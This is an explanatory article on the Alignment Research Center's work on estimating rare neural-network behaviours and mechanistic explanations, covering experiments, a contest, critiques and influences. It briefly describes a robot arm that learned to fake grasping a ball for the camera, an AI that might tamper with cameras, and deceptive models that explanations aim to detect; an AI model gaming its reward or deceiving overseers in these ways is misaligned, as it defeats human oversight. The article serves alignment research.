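ARC hoped to find explanations automatically by using gradient descent to adjust a general template to minimize total surprise. It expected to do this during the network's training, so that the explanation could take account of how training had shaped the weights. But real networks have no obvious list of yes-or-no choices to count, and ARC described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many missing details. Another open problem was how to keep the search for an explanation from biasing the resulting estimate.

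### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's first experimental paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), appeared in October 2024. It tested four methods of low probability estimation on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The models always output the token they scored highest out of 48,262, and the task was to estimate how often they would output a particular token.

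Wu and Hilton used eight distributions of inputs, including random English words, random Spanish words, strings of hexadecimal digits, and capital letters following "She screamed:". They drew each token independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens per model and distribution, all with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,536 (2¹⁶) times, so naive sampling would rarely produce the target.

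Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the model outputs the target exactly when the input begins with a certain word, which happens once in a million inputs. One could instead sample so that each input has a 50% chance of beginning with this word, and count each success as 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. About half the draws succeed, so the average is about 10⁻⁶, the true probability.

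Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) finds a suitable distribution by calculating how much each input token tends to raise the target's score, then making the tokens that raise it more common. It treats each input position separately, so it can miss cases where two tokens matter only together. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such cases because it takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score.

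The other two methods, both forms of activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values or output scores, and use it to estimate how often the target would get the highest score. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the vector of values in the model's last hidden layer into two uncorrelated parts. One part lies along a single direction that is especially important for the target, and the other contains everything else. QLD then applies the presumption of independence to the two parts and combines the first part of each sample with the second part of every sample. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

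For example, suppose the target wins only if both parts are unusually large, and each is large once in 10,000 inputs. On average, about 6.55 of the samples will have a large first part and the same number a large second part, but probably none will have both. The artificial samples include about 43 combinations of the two, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸. This is correct if the parts are independent.

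Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the measure punishes underestimates more. An estimate of exactly 0 would have an infinite score, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens with known probabilities. The average scores, where lower is better, were as follows:

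| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for naive sampling. On average, both kinds of importance sampling did better than QLD, which did better than naive sampling. The results varied a lot between distributions. On random Spanish words, for instance, QLD beat MHIS for all three models.

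QLD's main weakness was that it assumed independence. Its score improved with many more samples but levelled off, still worse than the scores of importance sampling. Two uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, for example if both tend to take extreme values on the same inputs, and more samples don't correct for that.

QLD, which relies on the presumption of independence, could estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs worked better. QLD was also a weak test of deductive estimation. It gets the distribution of each part from samples and uses only the last hidden layer, so it is mostly an inductive method with one independence assumption added. Hilton said in the 2025 talk that ARC hoped for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

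ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives two reasons for continuing despite the result. First, a search can fail completely. If a model computes the hash function SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random immediately gives a sensible probability. Second, an estimate from internal values would offer a new way to make failures less likely during training. Lowering an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Both reasons are sound in principle, but the experiments didn't include a case where search was impossible.

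Later work on the same models made the ranking less clear. The adjustment formula requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore introduced a score that needs no adjustment and remains finite for an estimate of 0. The paper found that importance sampling often returned exactly 0 for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

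Their own method replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁸, for example, is the product of eight steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the method keeps the internal values that bring the target closest to winning, copies them, and varies the copies at random. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The new method also relies on an independence assumption by default, because it draws the internal values from a fitted distribution with independent coordinates.

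### Deduction-projection estimators

Gabriel Wu's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), develops a more deductive approach. It defines a family of methods that alternate between deduction steps, which are exact calculations, and projection steps, which replace a result that has become too complicated with a simpler approximation. Without the projection steps, the answer would be exact, but the calculation would usually take too long.

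Covariance propagation, from ARC's 2022 paper, is one of these methods, and Wu works it out for MLPs. The method describes the values at each layer by a bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying by a table of weights A and adding constants b gives another bell curve, with mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ, so this step is exact. For a single value with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean after ReLU is also exact:

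E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The projection step then replaces the distribution of the values after ReLU with the bell curve that has the same means and covariances.

This causes errors even for a single number. If z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ReLU(z) has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation is negative about 25% of the time, although ReLU never gives a negative result. Applying ReLU a second time leaves the true mean at 0.40, but the formula gives 0.48. The errors should be smaller when each neuron adds up many unrelated values, because such sums are closer to a bell curve.

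Unlike the universal estimator that ARC described in 2022, Wu's estimators don't take arguments as a separate input. The designer chooses in advance what kind of structure each estimator tracks, and each one works only for the type of calculation it was designed for.

In the thesis, Wu also used such an estimator to train a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, on a simple algorithmic task. Gradient descent can't directly maximise the share of correct answers. A tiny change to the weights almost never changes any answer, so the measured accuracy doesn't show which way to adjust them. Programmers usually minimise a substitute called cross-entropy, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Wu instead maximised a deductive estimate of the accuracy, which changes smoothly with the weights, and often reached a higher accuracy than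 training with cross-entropy did.

Wu called this the first compelling experimental example of deductive estimators outperforming traditional machine learning methods. The network was tiny and Wu had designed the estimator for it, so the result doesn't show that the approach would work on a language model. By October 2025, according to Hilton, ARC had turned from language models to theoretical work on MLPs with random weights.

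## Estimating network behaviour better than sampling, 2025 to 2026

When ARC moved to random networks, it also changed how it judged estimators. It had previously judged them by coherence, meaning whether their estimates were consistent with one another and with proofs, and free of predictable errors. Those conditions don't specify how accurate an estimate has to be, and ARC acknowledged in 2025 that it had lacked a benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. Under its new benchmark, a method succeeds if it estimates an average at least as accurately as Monte Carlo sampling does with the same amount of computation. Researchers can test this by experiment and sometimes prove it.

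The benchmark also fits ARC's intended use. Suppose a developer has a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, but is too slow to check every output after release. The developer could search for kinds of input on which the model often fails, and train it to fail less often on them. Both steps require an estimate of the failure rate, which sampling can't provide when failures are very rare. The scheme also needs a detector the model can't fool. ARC hopes mechanistic anomaly detection will help with this, but Mike Winer wrote in ARC's 2026 overview that nobody had turned that idea into a well-defined conjecture and that it was mostly on hold.

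### Estimates that don't generalise from cases

ARC now calls its deductive estimates "mechanistic". It has no formal definition of the word, but Winer's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic estimate never assumes unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. For example, a mechanistic estimator can't treat two neurons as correlated in general just because they were active together on 100 sampled inputs.

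Winer illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that treats the scores as unrelated coin tosses starts with 0 for every number and replaces only the 1,000 scores that were checked, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

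If the scores behave like unrelated coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from the mechanistic estimate of 0, whereas the average of 1,000 samples is typically off by 0.03, about a thousand times as much. If the scores don't behave this way, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong, but ARC holds that somebody could then state the reason and the estimator could take it into account. The estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't assume that the others are like them.

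### The matching sampling principle

Let M be a network with weights θ that turns a string of random bits x into a number. An estimator G takes the weights, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. Averaging the network's output over 1/ε² random inputs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. For ε = 0.01, this means 10,000 runs and an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

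ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle holds G to the same terms. For every kind of network there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε:

- G takes at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of M.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

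ARC argues for this with a circuit that has 100 input bits and one output bit. A simple calculation suggests that the output is 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs such a gap can't be an accident. Sampling detects it after about 10,000 runs. One possible reason for the gap is that different parts of the circuit share inputs, and π can include this fact. Another is that only the first 10 bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. In that case there may be no deeper reason for the 49%, but π can include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and G can then evaluate the 1,024 cases.

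If G has time for only 512 of them, it assumes 50% for the rest. On average over such circuits, its expected squared error is a quarter of that from 512 random samples. The advantage is modest because what remains to be estimated has no structure to exploit. ARC therefore asks only for a match with sampling in general, although it expects a much larger advantage for trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

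This version has a loophole: π could simply contain the average, and G could copy it out. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input c, called the context, and requiring G to estimate the average over x for a random c. For a network that plays a board game, c might be a position and x the random choices that decide how play continues. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

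The explanation π can't depend on the context c, and a 100-bit context allows about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to list. To do well, π has to describe something about the network that helps estimate most of them. ARC doesn't require accuracy for every c, because a context could encode a difficult program that π contains no information about.

Sampling meets the conditions on time and error without explaining anything, so the principle's only substantive requirement is that G be mechanistic. ARC can't define "mechanistic", which makes the general principle hard to refute. The principle is more useful as a source of specific problems, where researchers can usually agree on whether a proposed method generalises from samples. The conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in December 2026 was about estimators that strictly outperform sampling, which the principle doesn't require.

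### Explaining a network while it trains

A developer can use a good explanation only if they can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version of the principle. A training algorithm T takes a string of random bits s, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, and produces trained weights. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that receives the same s, takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and produces π. The error condition is the same as before, except that it averages over s as well as c.

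E can replay the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. If E takes as long as T, the developer needs twice the training compute, which ARC considers a small burden compared with a catastrophe.

Winer gives a reason from cryptography for watching the training instead of studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless, but a program that had followed the training from the start might still have information about how the network works.

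G doesn't have to check that π is true. Suppose T tries millions of random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E has access to this search, but no short argument from the weights alone would show that the average is high. ARC allows G to rely on E because the guarantee applies to the whole procedure, averaged over training runs.

### Wide networks with random weights

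ARC began by estimating the chance that a random direction in n-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of all k other randomly drawn directions. Treating the k conditions as independent gives 2⁻ᵏ, but the true chance depends on the angles between the k directions. For two directions 60 degrees apart, it is 1/3 rather than 1/4. ARC's method takes the directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the combined effect of the conditions so far. The same approach worked for random logical formulas and for the permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s. ARC later presented all these problems as averages of random products.

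Wu and colleagues then solved a version of the problem for wide MLPs. Their algorithm takes the weights of one randomly drawn network and estimates its average output over random inputs. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights, which describes a typical network but doesn't give the average output of any particular one.

The algorithm uses cumulant propagation, ARC's 2022 method of carrying means, covariances and higher cumulants forward through a computation, and never runs the network on any input. At each layer it replaces ReLU with a polynomial that fits well over the values each neuron is likely to take. The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. With K = 1 the algorithm tracks mainly the means, K = 2 adds covariances, and so on. For a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ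 as n grows.

This works because different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated. Their covariances are typically of order 1/√n, so an approximation that ignores high powers of them loses little accuracy. But a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore separate out the terms in which a neuron appears more than once and calculate them more exactly. When K is odd, they also track one extra total from the next order. Without these two corrections, the error stopped falling with width and the method was less accurate than sampling.

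One run of a network with width n and a fixed number of layers takes time proportional to n², so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε² is at most of order 1/n². It is faster because it stores the higher cumulants in a compressed form that is preserved through each layer. At width 256, the formulas suggest a speedup of up to 256 times, but they omit constant factors that depend on the number of layers. The proofs also assume that the activation function is a polynomial, so they don't cover ReLU.

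Wu and colleagues therefore tested the algorithm on ReLU networks. To get nearly exact answers for comparison, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling with evenly spread inputs instead of independently drawn ones improved on ordinary sampling by at most about ten times.

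These savings are in arithmetic operations, but ARC reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling. A small share of its operations takes up most of the time, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for hardware. Wu and colleagues expect that more engineering would fix this.

They also tested rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then a probability p. Sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of about p/N. When p is below 1/N, this is larger than p², the squared error of guessing 0. Using as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network, the algorithm had a typical relative error of under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. It remained better than every method they compared it with for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

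This is much stronger evidence for deductive estimates than ARC's experiments on language models, where importance sampling did better. Unlike QLD, the method uses every layer and no samples. But the networks are far simpler, and no part of them has learned to detect a rare trigger.

The last experiment used the estimates for distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher was a random MLP with 16 neurons per layer, and the student had eight. Since the estimate of the average loss changes smoothly with the student's weights, gradient descent can lower it without using any examples. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using similar compute per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates get worse as training makes the student's weights less random. The networks were also very narrow,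 and the method's advantage depends on width.

### A contest on deeper networks

Because of the trouble with depth, ARC offered prizes for better algorithms through the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the contest platform AIcrowd. Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

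The first paid round used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons and a budget equal to about 65,000 runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, helps explain why. In one measurement it cites, the gain from ARC's third-order cumulant propagation fell from 46-fold with four layers to an unstable 1.3-fold with 32. In another, also with 32 layers, a simpler version that tracks only means and variances had about 40 times the squared error of ordinary sampling. Small errors in the estimated means accumulate because they pass from each layer to the next without shrinking.

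The successful entries also exploited the networks' structure. These networks add no constants, so doubling an input doubles the output. Contestants could therefore account exactly for an input's length and had to test only its direction. Two teams independently chose the same non-random set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. This still isn't mechanistic by Winer's rule, because it assumes that the untested directions behave like the tested ones. Another entry combined sampling with mechanistic estimation. It ran samples through the network, measured the difference between their average at the sixth layer and a mechanistic estimate, and used it to correct the final answer, which reduced the error by a factor of about 2.4.

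The survey doesn't cover the top entries on the public leaderboard, whose creators had published nothing and whose errors were far smaller than any published method's. For the second round, the organisers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gave a weight of three quarters to a form of covariance propagation and one quarter to sampling, and reported an error about 25% below its baseline. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

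ARC has a general argument that clever sampling should not ultimately beat mechanistic estimation. A sampling method is a program that takes random bits and outputs an estimate, and if it is unbiased, its average output is the quantity being estimated. The matching sampling principle, applied to this program instead of the original network, implies that some mechanistic estimator does at least as well. But this argument assumes the principle, which the contest was meant to test for deep networks. The first round shows that ARC's existing algorithm is not such an estimator. Wu and colleagues list very deep networks, and narrow ones at high precision, as open problems.

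### Why trained networks are harder

The method for random networks starts with bell-curve approximations and tracks the simplest departures from them. Training can make one complicated interaction among many neurons matter more than all the simple ones, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order interactions will miss it. π can be empty for random weights, but for such a trained network it would have to identify the interactions to track.

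ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, since every network starts that way. The inductive step would be a rule for updating π after each small change that training makes to the weights. One idea is for π to describe a more structured way of generating random weights, under which the trained weights look typical. This would amount to compressing the network, since anything that makes its weights unusual also allows a shorter description of them. ARC doesn't think the idea works in its simplest form, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the structure that matters could then lie in the result.

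The first trained case ARC studied in this way has one very wide hidden layer. Its first weight matrix stays random, and training sets only the second. Even here, training could produce weights for which the largest cumulants are of high order, so ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs and lists the coefficients in π. ARC thinks a program could learn these coefficients alongside the weights. G must then sum an infinite series built from them to get the average output. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, G has enough time to do this by brute force. For layers that are wide, but not that wide, ARC was still looking for a fast enough method in late 2025.

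ARC has also worked on the problem with networks so small that a person might understand them completely. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied most receive a list of random numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second largest.

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Network's accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate of that accuracy |
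|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest network scores each of the two positions. For inputs x₀ and x₁, the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the plane. ARC checked each region and found that the network can make errors in only two of them, where a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048. This implies an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking each region is infeasible for ten numbers.

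ARC worked out the approximate role of five of the 16 neurons in the network with 432 weights. One of them holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC's researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. They still couldn't predict the trained network's 95.3% accuracy, because most of its other neurons have many connections and the small errors in each approximation add up.

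So a good idea of how a network works can be far from enough to produce a numerical estimate, even when the network is very small. ARC wrote in January 2026 that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. Later that year, Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which the weights have structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

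### What an explanation should leave out

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of its larger plans and explained why in a series of posts. Matolcsi's main concern was that an explanation can't cover everything. When a language model reads "Barack" and predicts "Obama", the ultimate reason is American history, which is outside the model. An explanation of the model should treat the pairing as just a regularity in the training data and take it as given.

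But if an explanation may take some facts as given, it is hard to say which. "The model behaves well when asked to" could also pass for a regularity in the data, but a deceptive model would show the same regularity, so accepting it without further explanation would not help detect deception. Demanding too much explanation is just as serious a mistake. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never check whether the model is deceptive.

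Matolcsi called this the problem of capacity allocation. At the time, ARC planned to search for explanations with a limited budget, guided by a measure of how important each fact was to explain. Matolcsi didn't know how to define such a measure and doubted that one was possible. Working backwards from a catastrophe detector would focus the search on dangerous behaviour, but ARC had no method for this either.

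The outside world caused related difficulties. If a model solves problems by running code or searching the web, an explanation of its success depends on facts about those tools. Some explanations also have to rely on goals. For example, people expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Explaining the diamond's safety by the AI's goals in this way would be useless, since an AI that wants the cameras to show a diamond may tamper with them.

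In a reply after Christiano's return in 2026, ARC dropped the idea that an explanation may take some facts about a computation as given. It had expected to accept rules such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" as facts about a chess program that need no explanation. It now holds that one should be able to work out from the program itself how losing a queen affects the result, more accurately than by playing out games.

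The change relies on a family of estimators G_m, where m is the computing budget. For a random quantity, G_m needs no explanation and becomes more accurate as m grows. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single explanation π, of about the same size, that helps G_m answer typical questions about the network. The explanation describes the structure that the network has learned. It can leave out unimportant details because G_m works them out, as far as its budget allows, when a question depends on them. In the earlier circuit example, π identifies the 10 bits that matter and G_m runs through the 1,024 cases.

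This removes the need to rank facts about a computation by importance, but only if the principle is true and someone can find the explanation. It replaces a vague requirement with a much more ambitious one, as ARC acknowledges in its reply. Experience with a network of 432 weights gives little reason to be confident about networks with a trillion.

Facts about the world remain a separate problem, since analysing a network can't reveal how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples because nature, unlike a trained network, hasn't been through a process that rewards looking good to people. It would prefer the simplest facts that account for the data. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a good account of the data shouldn't include it. ARC admits that it must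 still decide which facts to include, and it has done little work on this so far.

*steelmanning heuristic arguments* is by a researcher who had been a vocal critic of ARC's programme and then spent about three months at ARC. After that stay, the researcher described the post as a nuanced admission of having been wrong.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, with Hilton as vice-president of research. In *returning to arc*, Christiano presents the programme as a backup in case existing ways of aligning and controlling AI stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Christiano considers this 20% to 30% likely. The programme's success depends mainly on two bets.

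The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as the no-coincidence principle implies. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because physicists and mathematicians have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computational experiment. A trained network would differ from those cases only in being far more complicated.

The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones in neural networks, and the hope is that a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than an even chance. The history of mathematics is weak evidence for it, since people tend to notice patterns they can also understand, and gradient descent has no such limit.

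Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to explain models trained on real data, automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC had earlier put the chance of success at 10% to 20%, and Matolcsi's own estimate was much lower. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the programme is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months, because its claims are now specific enough for experiments to refute.

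## Which ideas were inherited and which were reached independently

Two research programmes can resemble each other because one borrowed from the other, because both borrowed from an older field, or because similar problems often have similar solutions. Evidence that helps to tell these cases apart includes citations, researchers who worked on both programmes, those researchers' statements about where ideas came from, and unusual definitions or theorems that appear in both and have no nearer source. Each kind of evidence can mislead. For example, people often cite work to set it aside, and a researcher who moves between fields may carry ideas in either direction.

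An influence counts as documented if ARC's researchers have acknowledged it. It counts as plausible if they knew the earlier work and the resemblance is specific, but nobody has acknowledged a connection. It counts as unsupported if the resemblance is only general or an older field explains it better.

### What ARC's researchers have said

ARC's researchers knew the earlier literature on logical uncertainty. Five of the 24 references in the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues concern the subject, including *Logical Induction* and Christiano's own 2014 report.

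*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* discusses earlier work on logical uncertainty mainly in one paragraph, which cites Gaifman, Hutter and colleagues, Demski and *Logical Induction*. Its objection is that these approaches concentrate on coherence and on inductive reasoning, such as predicting the next case of a pattern from earlier ones. If someone gave such a system the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture, the system would not automatically raise its probability for the conjecture. It would learn to rely on arguments of that kind only after they had led to good predictions.

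Christiano and colleagues think that people are in the same position. Mathematicians have learned that these arguments tend to work, and ARC wants to know what rule they are following. A footnote adds that a neural network trained to predict which statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but that ARC wants to understand what the network would have learned, not how it learned it. Christiano and colleagues end the paragraph by granting that theories of inductive reasoning "may help clarify the standards" for judging an estimator, the only contribution from logical uncertainty research that they acknowledge there. Jenner, summarising the paper in the month it appeared, expected it to remind some readers of logical induction and told them that ARC was attempting something different.

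In talks and interviews, ARC's researchers described other starting points. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that researchers who study the insides of networks have no agreed test of a good explanation. ARC wanted to find the "rules of the game", so it took mathematical proof as its closest model and relaxed the demand for certainty. Christiano also said that number theorists already have informal heuristic arguments for nearly every open question they work on, and guessed that about 90% of the ones they find really compelling are correct. One example was the unproved Riemann hypothesis. If it were false, the primes would have a strange periodic structure, which nobody would expect of a set that otherwise looks random.

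Patel asked whether ARC's methods could give a probability that RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure. Christiano thought that ordinary empirical reasoning would do much better, such as looking at how often people have found fast algorithms for problems that seemed hard. The Benford algorithm formalises this kind of reasoning. A heuristic argument would imply only that RSA is secure unless it has some structure that nobody has noticed. Christiano evidently saw the two kinds of reasoning as suited to different questions.

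Neyman's (2023) talk about ARC's work, *Heuristic Arguments*, began with a robot arm that developers had tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. This is a small version of the SmartVault problem and has no obvious connection with unproved theorems.

This testimony is weaker evidence than the paper, since a speaker explaining a project to a wide audience may well leave out the earlier technical work it drew on. Christiano's career is consistent with either account. According to Filan, who interviewed him in 2021, he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model team. In *AMA*, a public question session also held in 2021, Christiano said he left OpenAI mainly because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical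 work, which he had always expected to return to. He did not say whether that work included logical uncertainty.

### Probabilities for settled facts

Both programmes assign probabilities to mathematical claims that are already either true or false. Christiano had worked on this problem since 2013, so the idea plausibly reached ARC partly through MIRI. But Tao's 2012 post also assigns probabilities to such claims, and his influence on ARC is documented. The shared examples don't help to identify the source. ARC estimated in 2024 that a tenth of the digits of π are 0s, much as MIRI had given a 10% probability to a distant digit being a 7, but Gowers had also written about the digits of π, and the example is an obvious one.

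The two programmes disagree about what such probabilities have to be consistent with. A coherent reasoner's beliefs amount to a distribution over complete theories. Mark Xu told Filan in 2023 that a heuristic estimator can't work like this, because determining which states of a circuit are logically possible is too hard. Another reason he gave was that, for anomaly detection, ARC may need to leave one mechanism out of an estimate. That can mean supposing that A and B are both on but "A and B" is off, which no distribution over possible states allows.

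ARC's list of desired properties is closer to the definition of a pseudo-expectation, from theoretical computer science, than to coherence in the older sense. A pseudo-expectation is a rule that assigns an average to every simple polynomial in some variables, even though no real distribution may have those averages. It gives 1 an average of 1, makes the average of a sum equal the sum of the averages, and never gives a square a negative average. ARC's first three properties generalise these requirements, and Christiano and colleagues justify their interest in negative values for squares by the importance of sum-of-squares proofs in theoretical computer science. They don't mention pseudo-expectations, so these are a plausible but undocumented source. Coherence in the older sense also requires probabilities to add up, but so does every theory of probability.

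Non-dogmatism is the clearest case of the older literature entering an argument at ARC. An appendix to the 2022 paper considers whether a true statement could ever look hopeless to a good estimator. It defines an estimator P̃ as sound if, for every true statement φ,

inf_{π₁, …, πₙ} sup_{πₙ₊₁, …, πₘ} P̃(φ, π₁, …, πₘ) > 0.

In words, however far some arguments have lowered the probability of φ, further arguments can always bring it back above some fixed level.

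A non-dogmatic estimator is automatically sound if the proofs it accepts are reliable. Christiano and colleagues cite five earlier works that build in non-dogmatism, including Christiano's 2014 report, and call it a reasonable principle. But they question whether it is fundamental, asking whether every sentence should keep some probability of being true "just because".

If we presume that cases are independent, and each of infinitely many cases has a 1% chance of being an exception to some law, the law has about a 0.004% chance of surviving the first 1,000 cases and a probability of 0 of holding in every case. An estimator that used only this presumption would give probability 0 to almost every general law. A true law could get a higher probability only if some argument showed that exceptions become unlikely fast enough. So if a deductive estimator is sound without reserving some probability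 for every sentence, every true general law has a reason that someone could state.

This is essentially the no-coincidence principle, more than two years before Neyman published a conjecture based on it. The 2022 paper doesn't cite Gowers, so he seems to have given ARC a name and a defence for something it already believed. In *returning to arc*, Christiano attributes some form of the belief to most practising mathematicians and physicists, and says that physicists assign graduate students to an unexplained phenomenon until it makes sense. ARC's use of non-dogmatism as a contrast is documented, but it is only plausible that thinking about non-dogmatism led Christiano to the question.

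The appendix also considers how much probability a true sentence should keep. At most 2ᵏ sentences have a length of k bits, so if a well-calibrated estimator gives each of them less than 2⁻ᵏ, on average at most one should be true. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a true sentence of length k should keep a probability of at least ε × 2⁻ᵏ for some small constant ε. *Logical Induction* has a theorem of almost the same form. If the axioms don't refute a sentence, its limiting probability is at least a constant times 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This is one of the closest formal matches between the two programmes. But Solomonoff induction uses the same weights, and ARC's argument needs only counting, so it is at most plausible that ARC took the idea from *Logical Induction*.

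### Trusting one's own estimates

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. If the system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. So it can prove that its proofs of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove that statement. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff at MIRI wrote about the obstacle this creates for an agent that wants to trust a successor that reasons as it does.

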